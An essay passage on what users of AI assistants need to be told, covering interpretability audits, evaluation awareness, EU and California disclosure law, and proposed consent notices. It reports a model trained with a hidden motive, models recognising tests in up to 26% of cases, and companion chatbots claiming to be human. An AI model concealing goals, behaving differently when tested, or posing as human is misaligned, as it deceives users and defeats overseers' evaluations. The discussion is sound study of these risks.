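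This is the best experimental evidence that a general account can make users more alert. The effect is small, and here it couldn't have improved anyone's score, because Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones. Contradictions may be a better sign of error in ordinary chatbots. Kim and colleagues found them in 3 of the 12 explanations ChatGPT gave for wrong answers and in none of the 12 it gave for right answers. Someone better at spotting contradictions would therefore probably avoid a few mistakes, but a wrong answer about painkillers can still be consistent.

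It's also hard to say which part of the video helped. All three videos explained how language models learn from data, so the tool and companion groups received some mechanistic information too. The benefit may have come from calling the system a machine.

### Feeling informed

A general account of how an AI system works could do harm if people overestimate what they have learned from it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how the devices worked. Most realised that they knew less than they had thought, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, and procedures, such as baking biscuits. People therefore seem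 especially poor at judging how well they understand the way something works.

The same thing happens with AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood a system after reading explanations of it, but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people became worse at predicting a system without noticing. The researchers suspect this was the same illusion. People may also draw conclusions about a whole system from an explanation of a single output, according to studies cited in *Explanation Navigator* (2026). If the assistant says it chose a monitor for its accuracy, our user might conclude that the assistant always puts accuracy first.

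Even an accurate explanation can lead people to overestimate what they understand. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites research showing this effect with scientifically correct videos, and suggests giving learners tasks afterwards that expose the gaps. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people who watched any of the videos became more confident in their judgments of what mental abilities language models have. Those who watched the machine video also felt more able to get a model to do what they wanted, though nobody tested whether they were. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) warns that people can mistake a feeling of understanding for an ability to control the system.

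Explanations can influence people even when they contain no information. In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment in which a person asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the person had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request without a reason. Adding "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new, raised this to 93%, about the same as a real reason did. With twenty pages, only a real reason raised agreement. People seem to listen more carefully when more is at stake, which is somewhat reassuring about medicines.

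In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a nutrition app that gave people either a real explanation of its recommendations, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but the study had only 30 participants, so this is weak evidence. Technical detail may also make bad explanations more appealing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant facts about the brain to bad explanations of human behaviour. Non-experts then found the explanations more satisfying, but neuroscientists didn't.

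A notice full of accurate facts about neural networks could work the same way. A company might even prefer such a notice to publishing an error rate or a commission, since explaining next-word prediction costs nothing and publishing those figures might drive customers away. A user who feels well informed after reading the notice may also be less likely to ask about either figure.

### Failures nobody has tested for

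The case for mechanistic knowledge is much stronger when experts have it. Tests only show how a system behaves in the situations somebody thought to test, but a person who understands why it behaves that way may be able to predict its behaviour in others. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers found that a simpler model with readable rules, trained on pneumonia records, rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They decided not to use a more accurate neural network, trained on the same records, on patients because it might have learned the same rule and others like it that nobody had noticed.

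Similar investigations are now possible on language models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model had represented the foreign language internally well before it switched, as though it had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Once engineers know the cause, they can remove the faulty examples and look for related problems that no user has reported.

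Inspecting a model's internals might also reveal an aim that isn't obvious from its behaviour. Anthropic tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive, which led it to put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips, among other odd behaviours. An automated auditor that could read translations of the model's activations identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Without the translations, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model, but it is an encouraging start for users worried about secret commissions.

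Perhaps the best argument for looking inside a system is that this may be necessary to judge its published error rates. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while writing code, the translated activations suggested that the model recognised the test in 16% of cases, although it never said so. On a popular coding benchmark the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations.

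Suppose a company runs 6,000 test tasks without a damaging action. Normally it could then say with 95% confidence that the rate of damaging actions is below 1 in 2,000. If the model recognised 26% of the tasks as tests and the company discards those, 4,440 remain, and the limit rises to about 1 in 1,480. If the model recognised nearly all the dangerous situations as tests, the clean record would be very weak evidence of how it behaves with a real bank account. Someone who saw only the model's behaviour could easily miss that it had recognised the tests.

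### Who needs to know?

Our user couldn't do any of this work herself, and her consent doesn't seem to require it. Experts can usually tell her what matters about their findings without explaining the mechanism. For example, she needs to know that a system underestimates the danger for people with asthma, but not which rule caused the error. If an inspection finds that an assistant favours one seller, telling her so is an incentive-level explanation.

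This asks her to take the experts' word for it, but she already does that when she reads an error rate, since she can't repeat the tests. She would still depend on experts if she learned about activations, because she couldn't check whether a translation was accurate.

Knowing a little about how the assistant works can still help her directly if it corrects a false belief, as recommended in the mental models approach. For example, she may believe that the assistant looks up every medicine in an official database. A company could add that the assistant produces equally fluent text whether or not it has good information, so a confident tone is no reason to skip the pharmacist. This might be particularly helpful for the many tasks that nobody has tested. It is also much shorter than a lesson on neural networks, and she can act on it.

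For everything else, she needs someone competent and independent to look inside on her behalf. Anthropic itself carried out the inspections of Claude described here. It has released the code and some trained translators for models that anyone can download, so outsiders can study those models. But they would need access to Claude's activations to use the method on Claude, and only Anthropic can give them that. An outside inspector can have conflicts of interest too. If the company chooses and pays the inspector, the user has the same reason to ask about that arrangement as a patient has to ask about a doctor's shares.

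Competence is a harder problem for now, because even an honest inspector would miss a great deal. Suppose that 10% of assistants have a hidden aim, and that an inspection finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance that an assistant has a hidden aim is

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086

or 8.6%, hardly lower than before. With a method that found 90% of hidden aims, it would fall to about 1.1%. The 15% comes from a single artificial test, and an auditor who failed to identify the motive might still have noticed that something was wrong. But if a company advertises that experts have examined its assistant and found no hidden aims, users should also hear how often that kind of examination finds one that is there.

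## What do current laws require users to be told?

Companies have little to gain from disclosing error rates or commissions, so users may learn about them only if the law requires it, which it currently seldom does. Most of the duties that now apply to AI assistants concern telling users that they are dealing with an AI. Lawmakers wrote the stricter rules for other situations or have postponed them.

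### "You are talking to an AI"

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, the duty covers agents and voice assistants as well as chatbots, so it would cover our user's assistant. The duty applies even if the service is free or the company is based outside the EU.

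A company need not give the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. This exception could be large, since nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised the chatbot as an AI without a label. If courts accept such evidence, the makers of familiar chatbots may not have to notify their users at all. The duty would still matter for, say, an AI that speaks in a convincing voice on the telephone.

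The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must give a clear notice that it isn't. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always tell them they are talking to an AI, and by default must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law excludes bots used only for purposes like customer service or technical help, but a general assistant that remembers its users and chats about their feelings may well be covered.

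The California law requires only the notice, and contains no express rule against a chatbot contradicting it. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. Pi answered that it was an AI, but chatbots on Character.ai, Nomi and Kindroid claimed to be human, and one on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". These answers don't prove that anyone broke the law, because some of the chatbots were playing characters, including Oscar Wilde, and the companies may have displayed a notice elsewhere on the screen.

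Italy has a similar rule for medicine. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, report that Article 7 of Law 132/2025 requires patients to be told whenever AI is used in their care. American law, as Cohen reads it, generally doesn't require doctors to mention AI. The Italian rule also seems to treat software that sharpens a scan the same as a system that recommends surgery. Santangelo and colleagues would make disclosure depend on materiality, and don't think every background algorithm needs its own consent form. Patients who hear the same sentence at every visit will probably stop noticing it, but the Italian rule has the advantage that doctors don't get to decide which uses of AI their patients would care about.

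### Instructions that go to someone else

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a set of instructions that is the most thorough functional explanation in any of these laws. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and certain regulated products and their safety components, including many medical devices.

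The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that include:

- what the system is for
- how accurate it is, by which measures, and what is known to affect its accuracy
- the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people
- any changes to the system that the provider has already planned

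The instructions required by Article 13 would have given users of the fictional symptom checker nearly all the information they needed, including its poor results for older women. But the instructions go to deployers, meaning organisations and professionals that use the system in their work, not people who use it privately at home. A hospital would learn the error rate, but nothing in Article 13 requires it to tell patients. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, but this too is only identity disclosure.

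According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, legislators wanted deployers to understand a system's strengths and limitations and to be able to meet their own legal duties. Informing deployers is sensible because a hospital can test a system or refuse to buy it, as Hatherley would want, while a patient can't. But it doesn't help the patient decide whether to accept the risks that remain.

Deployers will also have to wait for the instructions. The duty to provide them was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and legislators thought keeping the old date would raise costs too much. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless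 their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy a device in 2029 without Article 13 instructions if the manufacturer had sold the same model since 2027. The EU's separate medical device rules would still apply.

None of this is likely to help our user. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, so an assistant sold for everyday questions probably isn't high-risk, even if many people ask it about their medicines.

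### A phone contract for €10 a month

The main European right to an explanation of how an automated system works comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It restricts decisions that a computer makes entirely by itself and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. People facing such a decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Explicit consent is one of the grounds on which a company may make these decisions, so the explanation can directly affect whether a person agrees.

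The EU's highest court explained what the phrase requires in a case about a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) indicated she couldn't afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the assessment, but D&B replied that its method was a trade secret. It had told her only that it gave certain facts about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

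An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had already told her enough. She sued again. The next court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should hand over the facts it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges that earned each value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

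In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company also can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain.

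The judges reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people exercise their right to give their side and contest an automated decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. They suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result.

Suppose a company awards points for forty facts about each applicant and requires 50 points for a contract. An applicant with 44 points would learn little from a formula with forty weights, especially if she didn't know how the company had coded her answers. It would be far more useful to tell her that she would have scored 53 at her previous address. She would then know that she was refused because of her address, and could object if the company had the wrong one or if she thought the practice unfair.

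This kind of explanation also works for systems that nobody fully understands, because the company can change one fact, run the system again and see whether the result changes. But the company may be able to choose which fact to mention. If paying one old bill on time would have raised the applicant's score to 51, the company might prefer to tell her that, since it makes the refusal sound like her own fault. The explanation would be true, but she wouldn't learn from it that her address also affected the result.

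The judges ruled that a company such as D&B must show any information it considers a trade secret to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. They also held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret. CK may therefore have to rely on a regulator or judge to check the parts she isn't allowed to see, much as our user has to rely on an independent inspector.

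It made no difference that the phone company, rather than D&B, had turned CK down. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, in which the same court held that a score counts as an automated decision if the business using it "draws strongly" on it. But when our user asks about a painkiller, she decides for herself whether to take it. Nobody is making a decision about her, so she probably has no right to an explanation under these provisions.

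### When a person signs off

The GDPR right to an explanation may also not apply if a person makes the final decision. Most medical AI falls outside the right for this reason. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, calls this a paradox because human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation.

Human oversight may also do less than patients think. Santangelo and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read mammograms with help from an AI system. When the system suggested the wrong category, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5% of the time. If a doctor largely follows the machine, the patient has as much reason to want an explanation as CK did.

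Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output. A person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

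Article 86 also covers only some of the uses listed in Annex III. Many medical AI systems are high-risk because they are medical devices, which come under a different annex, so Article 86 wouldn't apply to them unless their use also appeared in Annex III. Ankolekar therefore seems too optimistic in treating the AI Act as a basis for patients to demand explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations.

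The right in Article 86 formally began to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people effectively challenge decisions on matters such as credit, insurance and housing. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, is less optimistic and predicts that the right will remain secondary to the GDPR. Ankolekar objects that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation would be in a clinic. The Court of Justice has partly answered that question, but in a case about a credit score. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident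 it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. This is mostly a functional explanation, but patients would be requesting it under laws about how a decision was made.

### Who has to say who is paying

Laws on incentives predate chatbots, and most cover particular trades. Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has largely applied since October 2025, governs political advertising. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers that use personal data to target people must also tell them the main criteria and the logic behind the selection. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU when the rules took effect, complaining of legal uncertainty and unworkable requirements.

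Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots. A campaign using a chatbot like theirs might therefore have to show people only the AI label, which had no measurable effect on persuasion in their experiment.

Financial advisers have stricter duties. Under MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on investment services, firms must try to prevent or manage conflicts of interest. If that isn't enough to protect a client, the firm must describe the conflict to her before doing business with her. Advisers who present themselves as independent may not keep commissions from the companies whose products they recommend. In the United States, a 2019 rule called Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to disclose important conflicts in writing before or when they recommend an investment. These duties can apply to a firm that gives investment advice through software, but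 not to an assistant that recommends blood pressure monitors.

Ordinary consumer law gives our user some protection. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices require companies to tell consumers when a seller has paid for a higher place in search results. If a chatbot's list of monitors counts as search results, which seems likely but not certain, the company would have to disclose a payment that moved one monitor up the list. A flat commission on every sale might fall outside that rule, although it could still tempt the company to recommend more expensive monitors. The rule also wouldn't require a company to disclose that it trains its assistant to keep people talking.

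### The duties side by side

| Rule | Who gets the information | Kind of explanation | Trigger | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | People interacting with an AI | Identity | Direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Applies |
| California SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots | Identity | A reasonable person would be misled, or the operator knows the user is a minor | Applies |
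| Italy's Law 132/2025, Article 7 | Patients | Identity | Use of AI in their care | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | Functional | Supply of a high-risk system | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | People subject to certain automated decisions | Mechanistic | A fully automated decision with significant effects | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People harmed by certain decisions | Partly mechanistic | A request about a decision based on an Annex III system | Formally applies, but depends on postponed rules |
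| Regulation (EU) 2024/900 | People who see political advertisements | Incentive-level | A political advertisement | Applies |
| MiFID II | Investment clients | Incentive-level | A conflict the firm can't adequately manage | Applies |
| EU unfair commercial practices rules | Consumers searching for products | Incentive-level | Payment for a higher place in the results | Applies |

Companies must give identity disclosures more often than any other kind of explanation, since Article 50(1) alone covers any chatbot in the EU that people might mistake for a person. Users of general assistants are least likely to be entitled to a functional explanation. The closest requirement in these laws is in the California act, which makes operators warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That warning is about as vague as "AI can make mistakes". These users are almost as unlikely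 to be entitled to an incentive-level explanation, because the rules on political advertising and financial advice don't cover the assistant's ordinary work.

### Why regulators start with identity

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give several reasons for telling people they are dealing with an AI, including preventing impersonation, deception, fraud and manipulation on a large scale. The Commission also expects people who know this to make better-informed decisions. A one-sentence disclosure is also practical because it works for every product, stays true after an update, and is easy for a regulator to check.

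The argument about impersonation seems sound, given the companions that claimed to be human. The argument about informed decisions is much weaker when people already know they are using an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think regulators wrongly modelled these notices on labels for online images and posts, where people often can't tell whether a person or an AI made the content. They would keep the notice that the chatbot is an AI but also require disclosure of its purpose and instructions, much as political advertising rules require the sponsor's name.

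They also acknowledge that a health department with a good reason to persuade people might avoid using a chatbot if it had to publish the instructions, because people who saw them in the experiment judged the campaign more harshly. This problem may be smaller than it looks, since those instructions told the chatbot to hide its goal. People might be more forgiving of a health department that openly asked them to get vaccinated.

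## How should the explanation be matched to the kind of reliance?

The law mostly requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, so a company that wants to tell them more has to decide what to include. No single notice can cover everything a general assistant does, because someone choosing a kettle needs different information from someone wondering whether to call an ambulance.

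The six-step procedure below is an original proposal for deciding what to tell users, and nobody has tested it. The three notices that follow it are also original, and their figures are fictional.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Name what the user is relying on. She might be taking advice, approving a single action or letting the assistant act while she is away.
2. List the worst plausible harms, and mark each as conflict-driven or capability-driven. Some, such as flattery, may be both.
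3. Ask whether she can detect each harm, undo it or refuse the risk, and what refusing would cost her.
4. Choose the least explanation that would change a reasonable user's decision. This includes decisions about what to check and how much access to give.
5. Test whether users understood it.
6. Ask for consent again when the system's powers or funding change.

Specifying what the user is relying on helps. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing permissions separately for reading, easily reversed edits, messages to other people, payments, and changes that are hard to reverse. This is more useful than giving an agent a single level of autonomy, because the same agent can take both trivial and serious actions.

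In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues also favour targeted explanations over comprehensive ones, with more detail when the risk is greater. The company should start with the worst harms that the user can't detect or undo, and add other facts only if they might lead a reasonable person to act differently. It should then check whether several of the small facts it left out would together change the user's mind.

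The company could test a notice by showing it to people like its users, half of whom would see a version with a much higher error rate, and asking what they would do. If both groups made the same choices, either they didn't understand the figure or it didn't matter to them. Menon and colleagues warn that any rule on explanations may lead companies to do the bare minimum, and they advise policymakers to ask for evidence. The results of such a test would be good evidence.

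*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that consent to an agent can't be static, but that asking about every decision would probably fail, as cookie banners have. The company should therefore ask again only if a change alters the answers it gave earlier about what could go wrong or what the user could do about it. For example, it should ask again if the agent gains the power to pay new people, but probably not if the model only becomes faster.

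*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme for hospitals. Patients would get a general notice about low-risk AI, agree or decline when the risk is intermediate, and have a full discussion of risks and alternatives when it is high. The scheme sensibly considers what patients lose by refusing. A patient who refuses an AI note-taker loses nothing, since the doctor can write the notes, but one who refuses a chatbot proven to help with depression may do worse. The scheme covers how to ask patients in more detail than what to tell them, so a hospital could use it alongside the procedure above.

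### Three uses of one assistant

Suppose our user wants a new kettle, has felt dizzy since starting her blood pressure tablets, and wants the assistant to pay her bills while she is on holiday. The table shows the results of the first four steps.

| | Choosing a kettle | Interpreting dizziness | Managing a bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she relies on | Advice | Advice | Payments made while she is away |
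| Worst conflict-driven harm | She overpays for a mediocre kettle | None, if nobody pays for the answers | Her savings go into a poor product that pays commission |
| Worst capability-driven harm | The kettle doesn't suit her | She waits at home during a stroke | Her money goes to a fraudster |
| Can she detect, undo or refuse it? | Usually all three | She may detect it too late to undo it, but can ring a doctor instead | She may not notice for weeks or get the money back, but can refuse at the start |
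| Least explanation | Incentive-level | Functional | Functional, with limits and who bears the loss |

### Choosing a kettle

The notice should appear beside the list of kettles:

> We earn a commission on kettles marked "pays us". Outside auditors found this October that one in five of our top picks would not have come first without those payments. You can check prices and reviews on other sites. We won't order anything until you say yes.

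The notice leaves out how often the assistant recommends an unsuitable kettle, because the buyer would probably realize and could return it. It also leaves out the risk of electric shock, since she relies on the manufacturer and electrical safety rules to prevent that. An account of how language models work wouldn't help her choose.

If each of those distorted picks costs her $15 more than the kettle she would otherwise have bought, following the top pick without checking costs her an extra $3 on average. Some people would spend five minutes comparing prices to avoid that and others wouldn't, and both choices are reasonable.

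Real shopping assistants don't necessarily tell users this much. Alexa for Shopping is an Amazon agent that recommends and buys products. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether Amazon's profit margins and advertisers affect the recommendations.

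### Interpreting a symptom

The most urgent advice comes first, because someone having a stroke shouldn't have to read test results before finding it:

> Call an ambulance now if you have chest pain, a drooping face, a weak arm or slurred speech, whatever this assistant tells you. It can't examine you. In our October tests, it missed 6 of every 100 dangerous cases of dizziness. Describe the symptom before you say what you think is causing it, and ask your doctor or pharmacist before changing your tablets.

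The sentence about describing the symptom first is meant to guard against sycophancy. If she begins by saying it's probably the heat, the assistant may agree with her. The experiments on sycophancy were about personal conflicts, so a company should test whether this advice works for symptoms.

The notice leaves out the company's funding, on the assumption that no clinic or drug company pays for the answers. If a clinic began paying for referrals, the company would have to add that to the notice and ask users for consent again. The notice also leaves out the assistant's average accuracy on health questions, because that average could hide poor results on dizziness.

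The company would need to test several hundred dangerous cases to justify the figure. If it tested only 50 and the assistant missed 3, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. With 30 misses in 500 cases, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 8%.

### Managing a bank account unattended

She couldn't let an outside assistant do this at all at several large American banks. In *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Albu (2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can give some providers read-only access to their account information. Bank of America believes a human should approve money leaving an account.

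Customers who give an agent access may have to bear the losses. 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citi changed its terms in November so that whatever an authorised outside agent does counts as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent.

Suppose that her bank does allow it, and that the company has set strict limits:

> While you're away, this assistant can pay the eight companies you've approved, up to $300 a week in total. It can't add payees or touch your savings. In tests, about 1 task in 2,000 ended in a wrong or missed payment. Your bank may not refund you, even if someone hacks the assistant. We'll text you after each payment. You can end its access by replying STOP.

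The notice begins with what the assistant can do because people seem to care about that most. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students using a general-purpose agent objected to unauthorised actions rather than incorrect output.

If the assistant carries out ten tasks a week for three weeks, the chance of at least one wrong or missed payment is about 1.5%. With the weekly limit, she can lose at most $900 in payments, so her expected loss is at most about $13. If the assistant could spend the whole $12,000 in her account, her expected loss could be as much as $180. The limit helps her more than any further explanation of the error rate would.

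The limits also shorten the notice. The assistant can't pay a stranger, so the notice needn't explain how a fraudster might trick it into doing so. It can't choose a savings account either, so the company can't use it to steer her towards one that pays the company commission. If the company later lets the assistant choose accounts, it should tell her who pays it commission and ask for her consent again.

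She would also want a fuller record than a text message. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends logs of what an agent did, when, and under what authorisation, and says that ending the agent's access should stop any payments under way.

### Who should hold the deeper explanation?

All three notices leave out how the assistant works and how the company or its auditor arrived at the figures. Someone else has to understand these things for the user, because she can't check them herself.

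When a doctor uses the AI, the doctor is the obvious person to understand the details. Stein and colleagues interviewed 20 members of patient advisory councils at an American hospital network, who wanted hospitals to tell patients about AI but expected clinicians to interpret its output and make the final decision. Most were highly educated, so they may not represent other patients. A patient quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said he wouldn't ask a plumber what tool he used. Another wanted to know if AI was used, because it would have influenced the doctor's opinion. In a survey cited in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), 63% of US adults said it was very true that they would want to be notified about AI in their care. Many patients seem happy to leave the details to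 a doctor but still want to know that AI is involved.

As Stein and colleagues point out, the doctor needn't know exactly how the system works, any more than how a CT scanner works. But the doctor does need to know when to doubt the system's results. Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues, in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, base the need for consent largely on who makes the decision. They think a device that monitors the depth of anaesthesia needs no separate consent, but a system that sets the dose itself does. The distinction is useful, but it no longer holds if doctors nearly always follow the system's recommendations.

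Sometimes nobody nearby has the necessary knowledge. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with software designed for places without trained people to read X-rays. Brown and Yamoah say that patients don't learn that an AI has analysed their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask a person to check. The software may still be much better than no screening, but patients have nobody to rely on for an explanation.

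Our user's assistant has no doctor behind it, so auditors and regulators would have to do this work. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, offer a list of questions that an auditor could ask. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person. Their auditor would ask:

- In what setting does the system work, and what rules apply there?
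- Whose interests should it serve?
- How did the designers find out what those people's interests are?
- If their interests conflict, whose come first?
- Does the system actually serve them?
- Is it careful enough for the setting?

For the kettle list, the question about whose interests come first would show whether the company treats sellers as customers too.

An auditor, like anyone who inspects a model's internals, needs access, competence and independence from the company. She also needs some power to act. If she finds that commissions are distorting the list but is allowed to tell only the company, buyers are no better off. A regulator can order changes, but may have fewer specialists than the company it regulates. Auditors and regulators could both earn trust by publishing their past mistakes.

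### Does delegation empty consent of content?

If our user leaves all of this to experts, she may seem to have agreed only to "whatever they think best". That would be deference, which people can give without knowing anything about the risk.

A user can delegate the explanation to an expert and still make the decision herself. The expert can find out why an AI assistant misses 6 in 100 dangerous cases of dizziness, but the user has to decide whether that is good enough for her. If the expert could have reported something that would have made her refuse, her consent is meaningful; otherwise, she is only deferring.

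The objection is harder to answer when a user can't choose her experts or find out what they concluded. Spector-Bagdady and London describe medical care as a division of labour among many people with their own obligations, so some delegation is unavoidable. But a patient who doesn't know who checked a system, or what they checked for, can hardly be said to have relied on their judgment.

### Where consent can't do the work

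Even a well-informed user can consent only to risks she takes for herself, such as a wrong payment from her own account. She can't accept risks on other people's behalf. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that access to a shared calendar doesn't give an agent authority to cancel someone else's meeting. In tuberculosis screening, a patient whose case is missed can infect people who never went to the clinic.

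Children can't give valid consent alone either. Menon and colleagues note that American guidelines require doctors to get a child's agreement as well as a guardian's consent. At home, a parent may approve a chatbot months before the child talks to it about self-harm. California's chatbot law requires some protections for minors, but researchers quoted in the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* consider it only a starting point.

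An adult in crisis may be unable to weigh a warning that she would understand on another day. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* recommends that, as part of the treatment agreement, therapists and patients discuss the limits of AI, its crisis boundaries, and how either of them can revisit the plan. A chatbot used without a therapist needs a safe default that applies regardless of what the user agreed to, such as helping her reach someone who can help.

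Consent also means little if people can't refuse. An employee whose company requires her to use an assistant, or a claimant whose benefits office uses one to sort applications, may click "I agree" only because refusing would mean losing a job or an income. Stein and colleagues think people may value knowing about AI even when they can't refuse it. Knowing could also help them complain or ask for a human review. But the organisation that imposed the system should be responsible for its risks.

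Finally, nobody can yet estimate some risks. If nobody has measured how often an agent does serious damage, a user can't compare its error rate with the threshold B/(B + L). She doesn't need to know the probability if her loss is capped at $50 and she can afford that, but the harm from a missed stroke can't be capped this way.

### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure isn't enough for agents because users may never see the options an agent rejected. They want US law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that build and run consumer agents, starting in regulated fields such as health and finance. Companies would have to:

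- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
- not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm users' interests
- get informed consent before using data for anything beyond the user's instructions
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

The duty would cover only tasks a user had delegated. It would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. Courts probably wouldn't create the duty themselves, since traditional agency law requires the client to control the agent directly, so Congress would have to legislate.

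This would protect our kettle buyer even if she read nothing. But *Agents Aren't Agents* raises several objections. The companies that train, host and adapt a model all influence it, so its loyalty is inevitably divided. A completely loyal AI might also help its user hide a crack in a house from buyers. The Stanford proposal mostly avoids this problem because it targets companies' conflicts of interest and doesn't require blind obedience. A more practical objection is that companies could weaken the duty through their terms of service, so a law would have to stop users from signing it away.

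It can also be hard to say what loyalty requires. Benthall and Shekman distinguish between obeying a person's instructions and serving her best interests. An email provider serves a user's best interests when it keeps deleted messages for a while in case she deleted them by mistake. But if our user insists on an expensive red kettle, an assistant that keeps recommending a cheaper one would be annoying and perhaps disrespectful.

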